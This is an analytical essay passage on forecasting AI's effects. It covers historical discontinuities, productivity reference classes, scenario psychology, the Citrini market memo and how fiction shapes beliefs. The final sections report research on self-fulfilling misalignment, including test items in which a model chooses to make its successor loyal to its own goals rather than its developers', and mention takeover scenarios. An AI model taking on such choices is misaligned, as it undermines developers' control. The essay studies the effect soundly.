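The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than a base rate. The result also depends on the curve they extended. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But the growth in warship size had been accelerating, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

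Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in size, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. This difference matters more for AI than the overall rate of jumps, because it means we should be less surprised by a jump in an AI benchmark than by one in national productivity.

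The other finding is that smooth progress can cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. In 1919 one made the crossing, and the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI could make a similar jump if its error rate falls slowly until firms no longer need to check its work. Grace notes that someone watching both trends could have predicted some of these jumps.

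Only two of the trends, image recognition up to 2012 and chess up to 2018, were about AI. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress, but two trends from before ChatGPT provide very little evidence about current systems.

### One question, three reference classes

A finance minister who wants to know when AI will clearly speed up productivity growth across a rich economy could look at how long earlier general-purpose technologies took. The table shows the delays from Watt's patent of 1769 to 1830, from Edison's power stations in 1881 to 1920, and from the first microprocessor in 1971 to 1995, when American productivity growth picked up.

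| Reference class | Delay | If AI's clock started in 2012 | If it started in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 61 years | 2073 | 2083 |
| Electricity | 39 years | 2051 | 2061 |
| Computers | 24 years | 2036 | 2046 |

The answers range from 2036 to 2083. The earlier starting date is the year deep learning took off in image recognition, and the later one is the year ChatGPT came out. The historical starting dates are just as debatable. For example, counting from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine, almost doubles steam's delay.

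Each delay is about two-thirds as long as the one before. Continuing the pattern would give AI a delay of about 15 years, ending in 2037 if counted from the later start. This projection relies on only three cases and six dates that someone had to choose. Paul David, who made the comparison between electricity and computers famous, warned in David (1989) that the comparison would have many limits if taken literally.

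The minister also needs to know whether the faster growth will last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the electric dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity while it spread, then growth returned to normal. The dynamo kept leading to new inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. If AI is like the light bulb, she could see a boom within ten years and still be wrong to plan on it continuing.

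Data on how people use AI can help a little with the choice. Narayanan estimates that although 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, it accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He puts the productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, assuming AI makes those hours a quarter more productive. On the same assumption, a 5 percent gain would require AI in 20 percent of work hours. Reaching that share from 3.5 percent would take about five years if the share doubled every two years, and about 25 if it doubled every ten.

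The recent evidence is mixed. The trading firm in Lichtenberg's February 2026 article called daily use of generative AI at work "unexpectedly stable", based on survey data analysed by the St. Louis Fed, part of the American central bank. The firm also noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before. Both findings fit the slower reference classes better. But by one estimate, software and software research accounted for about half of the growth in American business productivity from 2017 to 2024, though a lot of that software isn't AI.

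Better AI could also raise productivity without anyone using it for longer. If it doubled people's output while they used it, using it for 5 percent of work hours would produce the same 5 percent gain, and that share of hours isn't far above Narayanan's upper figure. So AI's abilities matter more to the timing than his four stages suggest.

Surveys of workers are also limited because they record how often people use AI as a tool. All three reference classes in the table are tools. If AI agents start finishing whole projects on their own, workers' answers won't include that work. To find out whether AI belongs in a different class, statisticians would have to ask firms how much of their finished work was done entirely by AI.

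## Do detailed stories improve or distort judgement?

Comparing AI with steam or electricity gives a forecaster a few dates but no story. Scenarios and fiction supply the story, and its details can change how likely readers think the outcome is. Take two claims:

- Before 2030, the American government takes control of a leading AI company.
- Before 2030, foreign spies steal a leading AI company's best model, and the American government takes control of the company to prevent another theft.

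The conjunction rule means the second claim can't be more probable than the first. But it may well seem more probable, because it explains why a government would do such a thing. A well-chosen detail can therefore make a scenario easier to believe while making it less likely to happen.

### Adding a cause

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment on 115 people who should have been good at avoiding this mistake. The participants were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times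 as high.

The forecasters also answered a pair of questions about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered a similar pair about a flood:

| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
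| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it natural to ask how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. If Soviet tanks had driven into Warsaw, a diplomatic break would have been fairly likely, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both events happen. But if, for illustration, an invasion had a 2 percent chance and a break had a 20 percent chance of following it, the chance of both would be only 0.4 percent.

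Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. The conjunction rule shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. The first group may have put the chance of a break too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. If so, the extra detail reminded the second group of a real danger and improved their forecast. But Poland was under martial law at the time and would have been hard for a professional analyst to overlook.

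Forgetfulness can't explain the mistake when the same person sees both versions. In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, would reach the 1981 final. Of these, 72 percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. (He actually won the first set and lost the match, which they had ranked as the least likely outcome on average.)

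Another possible explanation is that people take "probable" to mean something like "typical". In a further experiment, Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word by asking students to bet on a sequence of die rolls. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and a bet won $25 if the chosen sequence appeared in 20 real or imagined rolls. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one and can't appear without it. But the longer one has a more typical share of green, and 65 percent of those who played for real money chose it.

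Motives work in much the same way as causes. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the possible findings by likelihood. They thought it more likely that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind immediately. Writers of AI scenarios look for the same qualities when they decide why a machine would deceive its makers.

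The problems were designed to produce errors, so the results don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life. They do show that added detail can make a scenario more convincing to a reader when it should make it less convincing.

### Imagining without explaining

Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely, even if they don't explain why it would happen. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked some of 97 students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than the others did. Asking some students to also explain the victory they had imagined made no difference.

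Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to call to mind, even if nobody has given a reason for it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. But even in a simple case, imagining an event changed only some expectations. In his second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

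Yudkowsky objected that invented events are not evidence about real ones, but Carroll's result suggests that they may change people's estimates anyway. If the same thing happens with AI, a carefully argued scenario may change readers' minds for reasons that have little to do with its argument.

### Experts who imagined too much

Tetlock ran the most relevant experiments, because his participants were political experts thinking about several futures in detail. Scenario consultants sell this kind of exercise to companies as a cure for overconfidence. The economist Bryan Caplan described Tetlock's results on Econlib (2006). Some exercises covered the possible break-up of Canada, and others covered Japan's economy. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent.

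Anyone who bought a prediction-market contract on each outcome at those prices would pay $1.58 for a set that returns exactly $1. The experts arrived at their estimates by following each path in turn, such as one in which Quebec leaves, the Atlantic provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta starts to look towards the United States. Someone thinking about Alberta will find it hard to keep in mind all the futures in which Canada stays together.

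An obvious repair is to divide every probability by 1.58, but this doesn't undo the damage. Suppose an expert starts with these made-up figures:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | After dividing by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 60% | 65% | 41% |
| Quebec alone leaves | 25% | 45% | 28% |
| Several provinces leave | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| Some provinces join the United States | 5% | 20% | 13% |
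| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The total is correct again, but the chance of some kind of break-up has risen from 40 to 59 percent without the expert learning anything new about Canada.

Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but in these exercises, foxes judging their own subject made the largest errors because they took seriously strange possibilities that hedgehogs dismissed.

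In a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for experts than for educated amateurs, and larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It also grew with the amount of detail. When the experts had to face the fact that their numbers didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities that the exercise had given them, much as in the last column of the table.

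Caplan says that the exercises also made forecasts less accurate, because people raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. LeCompte more cautiously calls the evidence for this limited, which seems right, since two countries provide very few outcomes. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so a high estimate for a break-up wasn't obviously foolish. The total of 158 percent is a clearer error, because it would be wrong whatever happened.

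This is worrying for AI scenarios, which nearly always describe great change and probably attract many open-minded readers who already know the subject. An experimenter could look for the same effect by giving half of a group *AI 2027* and the other half a bare list of its forecasts. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2035 and of every alternative to it. If the totals were well above 100 percent only among those who had read the story, the storytelling would be the cause.

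Thinking about the past can have the same effect. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how experts on world politics reason about history. Experts who believed in a general law of history, and who liked settled explanations, were more likely to deny that events had nearly turned out differently. When encouraged to work through particular what-ifs, many experts surprised themselves. But the more effort they put into exploring alternative histories, the greater the risk of assigning too much probability to too many of them. Tetlock hopes that people become better calibrated by noticing how debatable their causal assumptions are, but this depends on their knowing when to stop exploring alternatives.

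### What scenario exercises can do

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. After an event, experts tend to remember giving it a higher chance than they did (hindsight bias). LeCompte reports that exercises about the conditions people had actually faced moved experts' memories partway back to their real forecasts, for both foxes and hedgehogs. In a made-up example, an expert who had given an event a 20 percent chance, but later remembered saying 50, might come down to 35.

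Further evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the team trained forecasters for less than an hour a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught them to question assumptions, identify the forces behind events, and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent, the rule that the experts on Canada had broken.

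Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Forecasting Tournaments* that trained forecasters did about 10 percent better than untrained ones. This is good evidence that training helps, because the team assigned people to it at random. But the estimate covers the training as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from thinking about scenarios.

Researchers studying scenario planning in business have also reported that it can widen people's estimates and make their choices depend less on how a question is worded. Wider estimates help only people who were overconfident. A manager whose 90 percent ranges contain the true sales figure only half the time should widen them, but doing the same would make a well-calibrated weather forecaster's ranges too wide.

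Considering several scenarios is probably better than considering one, but it doesn't always prevent distorted judgement. Tetlock's experts considered many futures and still went wrong. The number of scenarios matters less than whether people use them to estimate probabilities or to find out what could go wrong with a plan.

Suppose a university can sign a ten-year contract with an AI company for $1 million a year, or renew its contract every year for $1.1 million. The long contract looks better until someone writes a scenario in which the company collapses and the university loses $2 million. Even without a probability, the scenario has helped, because nobody had considered a collapse and the university can now ask for a way out of the contract.

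But the university does need to estimate the probability that the company will collapse when deciding whether to pay $100,000 a year for flexibility. On average, the flexibility is worth that price only if the chance of collapse is more than 5 percent in a given year. If the real chance is 2 percent but the university believes it is 8 percent because of a vivid story, it will overpay.

Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but that relying on them as the main way to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading.

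### Ten steps at 80 percent

People who distrust AI scenarios often describe them as long chains of guesses. Imagine a scenario with ten steps, in which the first is that AI systems become able to do most AI research. In later steps, one company pulls far ahead, its government gets involved, a rival country speeds up, and the company cuts its safety tests short. A critic who considers each step separately, and thinks each is 80 percent likely, can multiply the ten figures and get only about 11 percent. The scenario's author could reply that the steps aren't independent. If AI systems really can do most AI research, each of the other nine steps might be 95 percent likely. The total is then

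0.8 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.50.

The critic and the author needn't disagree about any single step. Suppose a later step is 95 percent likely if the first one happens and 20 percent likely if it doesn't. Its overall probability is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80,

which is exactly what the critic thought. They agree on all ten steps taken separately, and still differ by a factor of almost five about the whole story. The critic's mistake is to multiply the overall probabilities instead of the probability of each step given the earlier ones.

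The reply holds only to the extent that earlier steps make later ones more likely. Machines that can do AI research would surely make governments more interested, but it is less clear that they would make a safety test more likely to miss a fault. If only four of the nine later steps rise to 95 percent and the other five stay at 80, the combined probability is about 21 percent. An author who says that the steps support one another should therefore explain how this works for each step.

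In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Trump won, though a single result can't prove that the estimate was wrong. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will also help him in the later ones, so his chance of surviving each stage should have risen as he went along.

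The total also depends more than it should on the number of steps. If someone splits a step with an 80 percent chance into two equally likely ones, each should have a chance of about 89 percent. But people may give each half 80 percent because both seem fairly likely, which lowers their combined chance to 64 percent. Doing this for all ten steps lowers the total from 11 percent to about 1 percent. Small errors at each step also compound, so someone who estimates 70 percent for all ten steps when the right answer is 80 ends up with a total below 3 percent instead of 11.

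The experts on Canada made the opposite error. They divided the future into alternatives and gave each one too much probability, so their total was too high. A critic who divides one future into necessary stages and gives each one too little probability will underestimate the chance of the whole. Someone can therefore make an AI takeover look likely by listing all the ways it might happen, or unlikely by listing everything that would have to happen first, without saying anything false.

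For a reader who has not multiplied the probabilities of a story's steps, the critic's warning is still more useful than the author's reply. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a story made of likely steps is more appealing than it should be, while people neglect the many unlikely ways a careful plan can fail. The author's reply becomes important once the reader starts doing that calculation.

### Some safeguards

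The best-tested safeguard is to change how we ask the question. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. The students estimated what share of the men had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had also had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but how many students made it higher depended heavily on the wording:

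| How the researchers asked | Students who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, with a separate question about the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, with the separate question | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many supposed biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In this case most of the bias disappeared, but a quarter of the students still made the mistake when frequencies were the only help they had.

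Someone reading about AI can try the same thing. Out of 100 futures that could follow from today, in how many does the American government take control of a leading AI company before 2030? In how many of *those* had spies stolen a model first? When the questions are worded this way, it is hard to give a higher number for the second than for the first. But the students were thinking about real men who could be counted, so their results are only indirect evidence that this works for imagined futures.

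Readers can also write down their estimates before reading a scenario. If an estimate has changed by the end, they can ask which fact changed it. Learning how many chips China has is a good reason to revise a forecast, but remembering a frightening scene is not. If no fact changed the estimate, they should probably return to the first number. The evidence for this advice is fairly weak. It is that the experts' totals were sensible before the exercise, and that there are limited signs that those who kept their new estimates became less accurate.

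Readers could also give the opposite outcome equal attention. After reading how AI could take over by 2035, someone could spend as long working out how the world might reach 2035 without a takeover, then adjust the two probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent. Tetlock and Lebow similarly define good judgement as a balance between the conflicting intuitions people have when they approach the same history from different directions. But this definition is not a tested remedy. Imagining change affected Tetlock's experts more than imagining the status quo did, so equal time might not be enough to restore the balance.

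Working with others also helps. In the IARPA tournament, people who forecast in teams or prediction markets did about 10 percent better than people working alone. Tournament forecasters found out fairly soon whether they were right, but someone forecasting an AI takeover in 2035 won't, so it makes sense to start with the scenario's earliest steps, which other people can score within a year or two.

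## Do stories about AI change what happens?

People who score forecasts normally assume that publishing a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That is true of weather forecasts, but if a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, frightened depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used the example of a bank run to explain what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast can also be self-defeating. If a newspaper predicts long queues at the airport on Friday, and enough readers travel on Thursday instead, the queues don't form.

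### Why a successful warning looks wrong

Suppose an expert says that a new AI system has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. In response, the government orders safety work that cuts the chance to 10 percent, and no disaster happens. Her forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got for saying 50 percent, since lower scores are better. Yet the forecast may have been accurate when she made it, and it was certainly useful because it prompted the safety work.

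She could have given two forecasts, 60 percent if nobody acts and 10 percent if the government does. That would have been clearer, but only the second could be scored, because the government did act. Paired forecasts also give bad forecasters an excuse, since anyone who wrongly predicts a disaster can say that people listened to the warning.

One way to test the excuse that a warning prevented a disaster is to look at places where people ignored the warning. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics point out that countries that had done much less work also had few problems, though they may have benefited from software repaired elsewhere. A forecast about superintelligence would be harder to test, because the warning may reach every country and leave none for comparison.

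In principle, a forecaster can allow for her own influence. Suppose the chance of disaster is 60 percent if she says nothing, and falls by half a point for every point in the probability she publishes:

chance = 0.6 − 0.5 × published probability.

If a forecaster publishes a 60 percent chance of disaster, the actual chance falls to 30 percent. If she publishes 40 percent, it falls to 40 percent, so that forecast is accurate. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate public forecast exists as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in behaviour. The result is awkward for people who write warnings, because in this example the accurate forecast leaves the world in more danger than the exaggerated one.

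### A memo from June 2028

In finance, the best-known recent case is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026. Citrini is a small investment research firm, and it developed the idea with Alap Shah. The text is a memo to investors from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its peak of October 2026. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The story goes like this:

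1. From early 2026, companies replace office workers with AI agents, and profits and share prices rise.
2. The companies spend the profits on more AI, which allows more layoffs.
3. Output keeps growing, but displaced workers take worse jobs and spend less. Citrini calls output that never reaches ordinary consumers "Ghost GDP".
4. Businesses build their own software instead of renting it, so heavily indebted software firms default.
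5. People who had safe mortgages because they had good salaries start to default too.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 percent, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). The Edge Singapore linked the memo to falls in technology, delivery and payment shares, including drops of more than 6.5 percent for both DoorDash and American Express. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

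The market's fall had several other causes. Donald Trump had just raised a new tariff from 10 to 15 percent after losing a case in the Supreme Court, and Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* (2026) gave the ruling's aftermath as much weight as AI. IBM fell 13 percent after Anthropic said its coding agent could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. *Stock Market Update* noted that shares in asset managers were already weak because one of them, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. The S&P 500 had also had a larger fall, of 1.6 percent, on 12 February, ten days before the memo came out. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) attributed that earlier fall to the same fear of AI.

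The fall in the whole index is therefore weak evidence that the memo moved the market. The falls in DoorDash and American Express are better evidence, because the memo mentioned both companies and a tariff shouldn't hurt them six times as much as the average firm. Even if the memo caused all these losses, it didn't fulfil itself, because share prices in its story rise until October 2026. To fulfil itself, the memo would have to make employers replace their staff, perhaps because investors punished companies that seemed slow to do so. One bad day on the stock market doesn't show that employers did this.

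### Citadel's reply

Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Besides the points about real incomes and job advertisements discussed earlier, it argues that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, even if they keep improving. It adds that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than companies use now. Demand for that power would push up its price, and companies would keep workers wherever AI cost more.

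Citadel's point about price is sound, but how much it matters depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with. In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month. The manager costs $15,000 a month, so the price of AI would have to rise more than 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. Citadel would have a stronger objection if it disputed the $200 figure.

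Citadel also argues that the story breaks the rules of national accounting. Everything an economy produces is bought by someone, as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports, so total demand can't collapse while measured output rises. This is true of total demand, but consumption can still fall sharply while output rises. Suppose output is 100, made up of 70 in consumption and 30 in investment. If spending on data centres raises investment to 42 and output rises to only 104, consumption has fallen to 62, a drop of 11 percent. If the data centre boom then ends, output can fall too without breaking any accounting rule.

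Citadel thinks AI would cause a lasting slump only if it replaced nearly all labour and governments did nothing. Those conditions are stricter than necessary, at least for the headline unemployment figure in the memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, since American unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. The possibility of government action is a better objection. One reader of the memo on LessWrong asked why the central bank couldn't simply create more money. Another replied that even a 95 percent chance of the right response leaves a 5 percent chance of the wrong one, and that the memo was about risks of that size.

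### Where the scenario stands

By late 2026 the American economy looked very little like the one the memo described. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1 percent, according to PBS News' *U.S. continues to generate jobs, yet inflation is eroding Americans' spending power* (2026), down from about 4.3 percent when Citadel wrote its reply. WSOC-TV's *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that factories and builders, which had cut jobs in 2025, added almost 200,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of the boom in data centres. Economists also expected the central bank to raise interest rates to fight inflation, whereas the memo describes a deflationary spiral.

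A few figures fit the memo better. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that employment in professional and business services, which includes many office jobs, fell over the year. Announced job cuts rose 71 percent between October and November, but were only 6 percent higher than a year earlier and had many causes besides AI.

The June 2028 deadline is still some way off. To reach 10.2 percent by then, unemployment would have to rise from 4.1 percent in October 2026 by about 0.3 points a month, roughly the pace of the 2008–09 recession. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026), an automated summary whose figures don't all agree, reports a prediction-market contract priced at the equivalent of 29 percent in June 2026. That price doesn't measure the chance of an AI crisis. The contract pays if any three of five conditions are met before July 2028, such as unemployment above 10 percent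 and a 30 percent fall in shares. None of the five refers to AI, so an ordinary financial crisis could be enough.

To show that the memo worked as a warning, someone would have to name employers or officials who changed course because of it. Until someone does, the simpler explanation is that companies weren't replacing workers as fast as Citrini imagined.

### Readers in government

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027* and worried about the subject. But when Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

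This shows that the scenario got attention, but not that it changed a policy. It also shows how one story could have opposite effects. A reader frightened by the AI takeover may support a slowdown, which would make the forecast self-defeating. But one who mostly remembers that China is a few months behind may decide to go faster, which would bring the race closer to the one in the story. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Vance's answer is compatible with both.

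*AI 2040* is even harder to assess, because it recommends the events it describes instead of predicting them. The reactions described earlier were mostly arguments about its politics, as intended. An official proposal that borrowed something distinctive from the plan would be better evidence of influence than one that called for an agreement with China, since many people were already calling for that.

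### Do films change what people think?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this charge in a 2018 paper, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind, and the rest answered afterwards. The wording also varied, with some questions using the phrase "killer robots".

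Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With 500 people in each half, chance alone can easily produce a difference of five or six percentage points, so a small effect could have gone undetected. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just been reminded of it. But they chose what to watch, and people who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong.

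The same problem affects the many surveys that find a correlation between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI or robots. Experiments avoid it, and their results are modest. In one national survey experiment, pictures of menacing film AIs didn't change support for AI on their own, but they could when combined with certain texts. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, but the experiment wasn't about fear.

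One film probably has little effect on an adult who has already seen dozens, and an afternoon's experiment can't detect the effect of those dozens over twenty years. Fiction may also influence the few people who work on a subject more than it influences the general public. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events, a sensible way to look for influence that a public survey would miss.

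### Machines that learn from stories about machines

Stories about AI may influence language models more than any other audience. Developers first pretrain a model to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers, research papers about deceptive AI, and scenarios like *AI 2027*. If most AI systems in that text deceive their makers, a model predicting what "an AI assistant" will say next may predict deception. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

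Anthropic described a small real case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model sometimes repeated invented details from one of the company's experiments on deceptive AI, because transcripts of the experiment had ended up in the training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a small model, varying only the training text about AI. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed nearly everything about AI, including documents about villains such as HAL, which cut about 9 percent of the text. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version and behaving well for the other. These documents ranged from news articles to science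 fiction passages.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two options, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in only some of the questions, so the rest show whether the lesson carried over:

| What the model read | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
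|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad documents had a small effect that didn't. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance and are weak evidence that a model learned to be hostile. The model trained without AI text supports the hypothesis more, but the researchers removed factual and friendly writing along with the frightening stories, so we can't blame the stories in particular.

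Tice and colleagues also put all four models through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one given good documents. The model given bad documents now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps clear descriptions of bad behaviour make it easier to train that behaviour out of a model. However, some other ways of adding the bad documents, late in pretraining, caused a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

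These models are far smaller than commercial ones and had much simpler later training. Training each version took about 20,000 hours of specialised chip time, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Like the science fiction benchmark, the test measures only which written option a model picks. We don't know whether the effect of either kind of document would persist in a leading model.

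### What authors owe their readers

The measured harm from writing about hostile AI is too small and uncertain to justify stopping, and developers can deal with it themselves, since they choose their models' training data. Adding examples of good AI behavior worked much better than removing bad ones, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A group called Hyperstition has already collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI for this purpose. Many of the good documents also mention the danger, because they describe an AI system that considers doing harm and decides against it. Stopping would also hurt safety research, which took some of its test questions from *AI 2027*.

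An author who is still worried can use a marker to ask developers to leave the text out of training. Human readers lose nothing, but the marker works only if developers respect it.

Authors have stronger duties when readers can cause harm just by believing them. A story that names a company can cost its shareholders money the next morning, so the author should disclose any bet on its shares and say how likely the events are. Calling the story "a scenario, not a prediction" isn't enough, because readers still can't tell whether the author thinks the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent.

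The temptation to exaggerate is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, publishing 60 percent instead of 40 made a disaster less likely, but this works only while readers trust the number. Once they learn that the author inflates her figures, they will discount her later warnings, even accurate ones. She can get much of the benefit honestly by publishing both conditional forecasts, so that readers see how much their decisions matter.

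The influence of stories matters most when they are about an AI race. If an author writes that China will never agree to slow down, officials who believe this may not ask it to. The author should therefore say whether the claim is based on evidence about China or was only needed for the plot.
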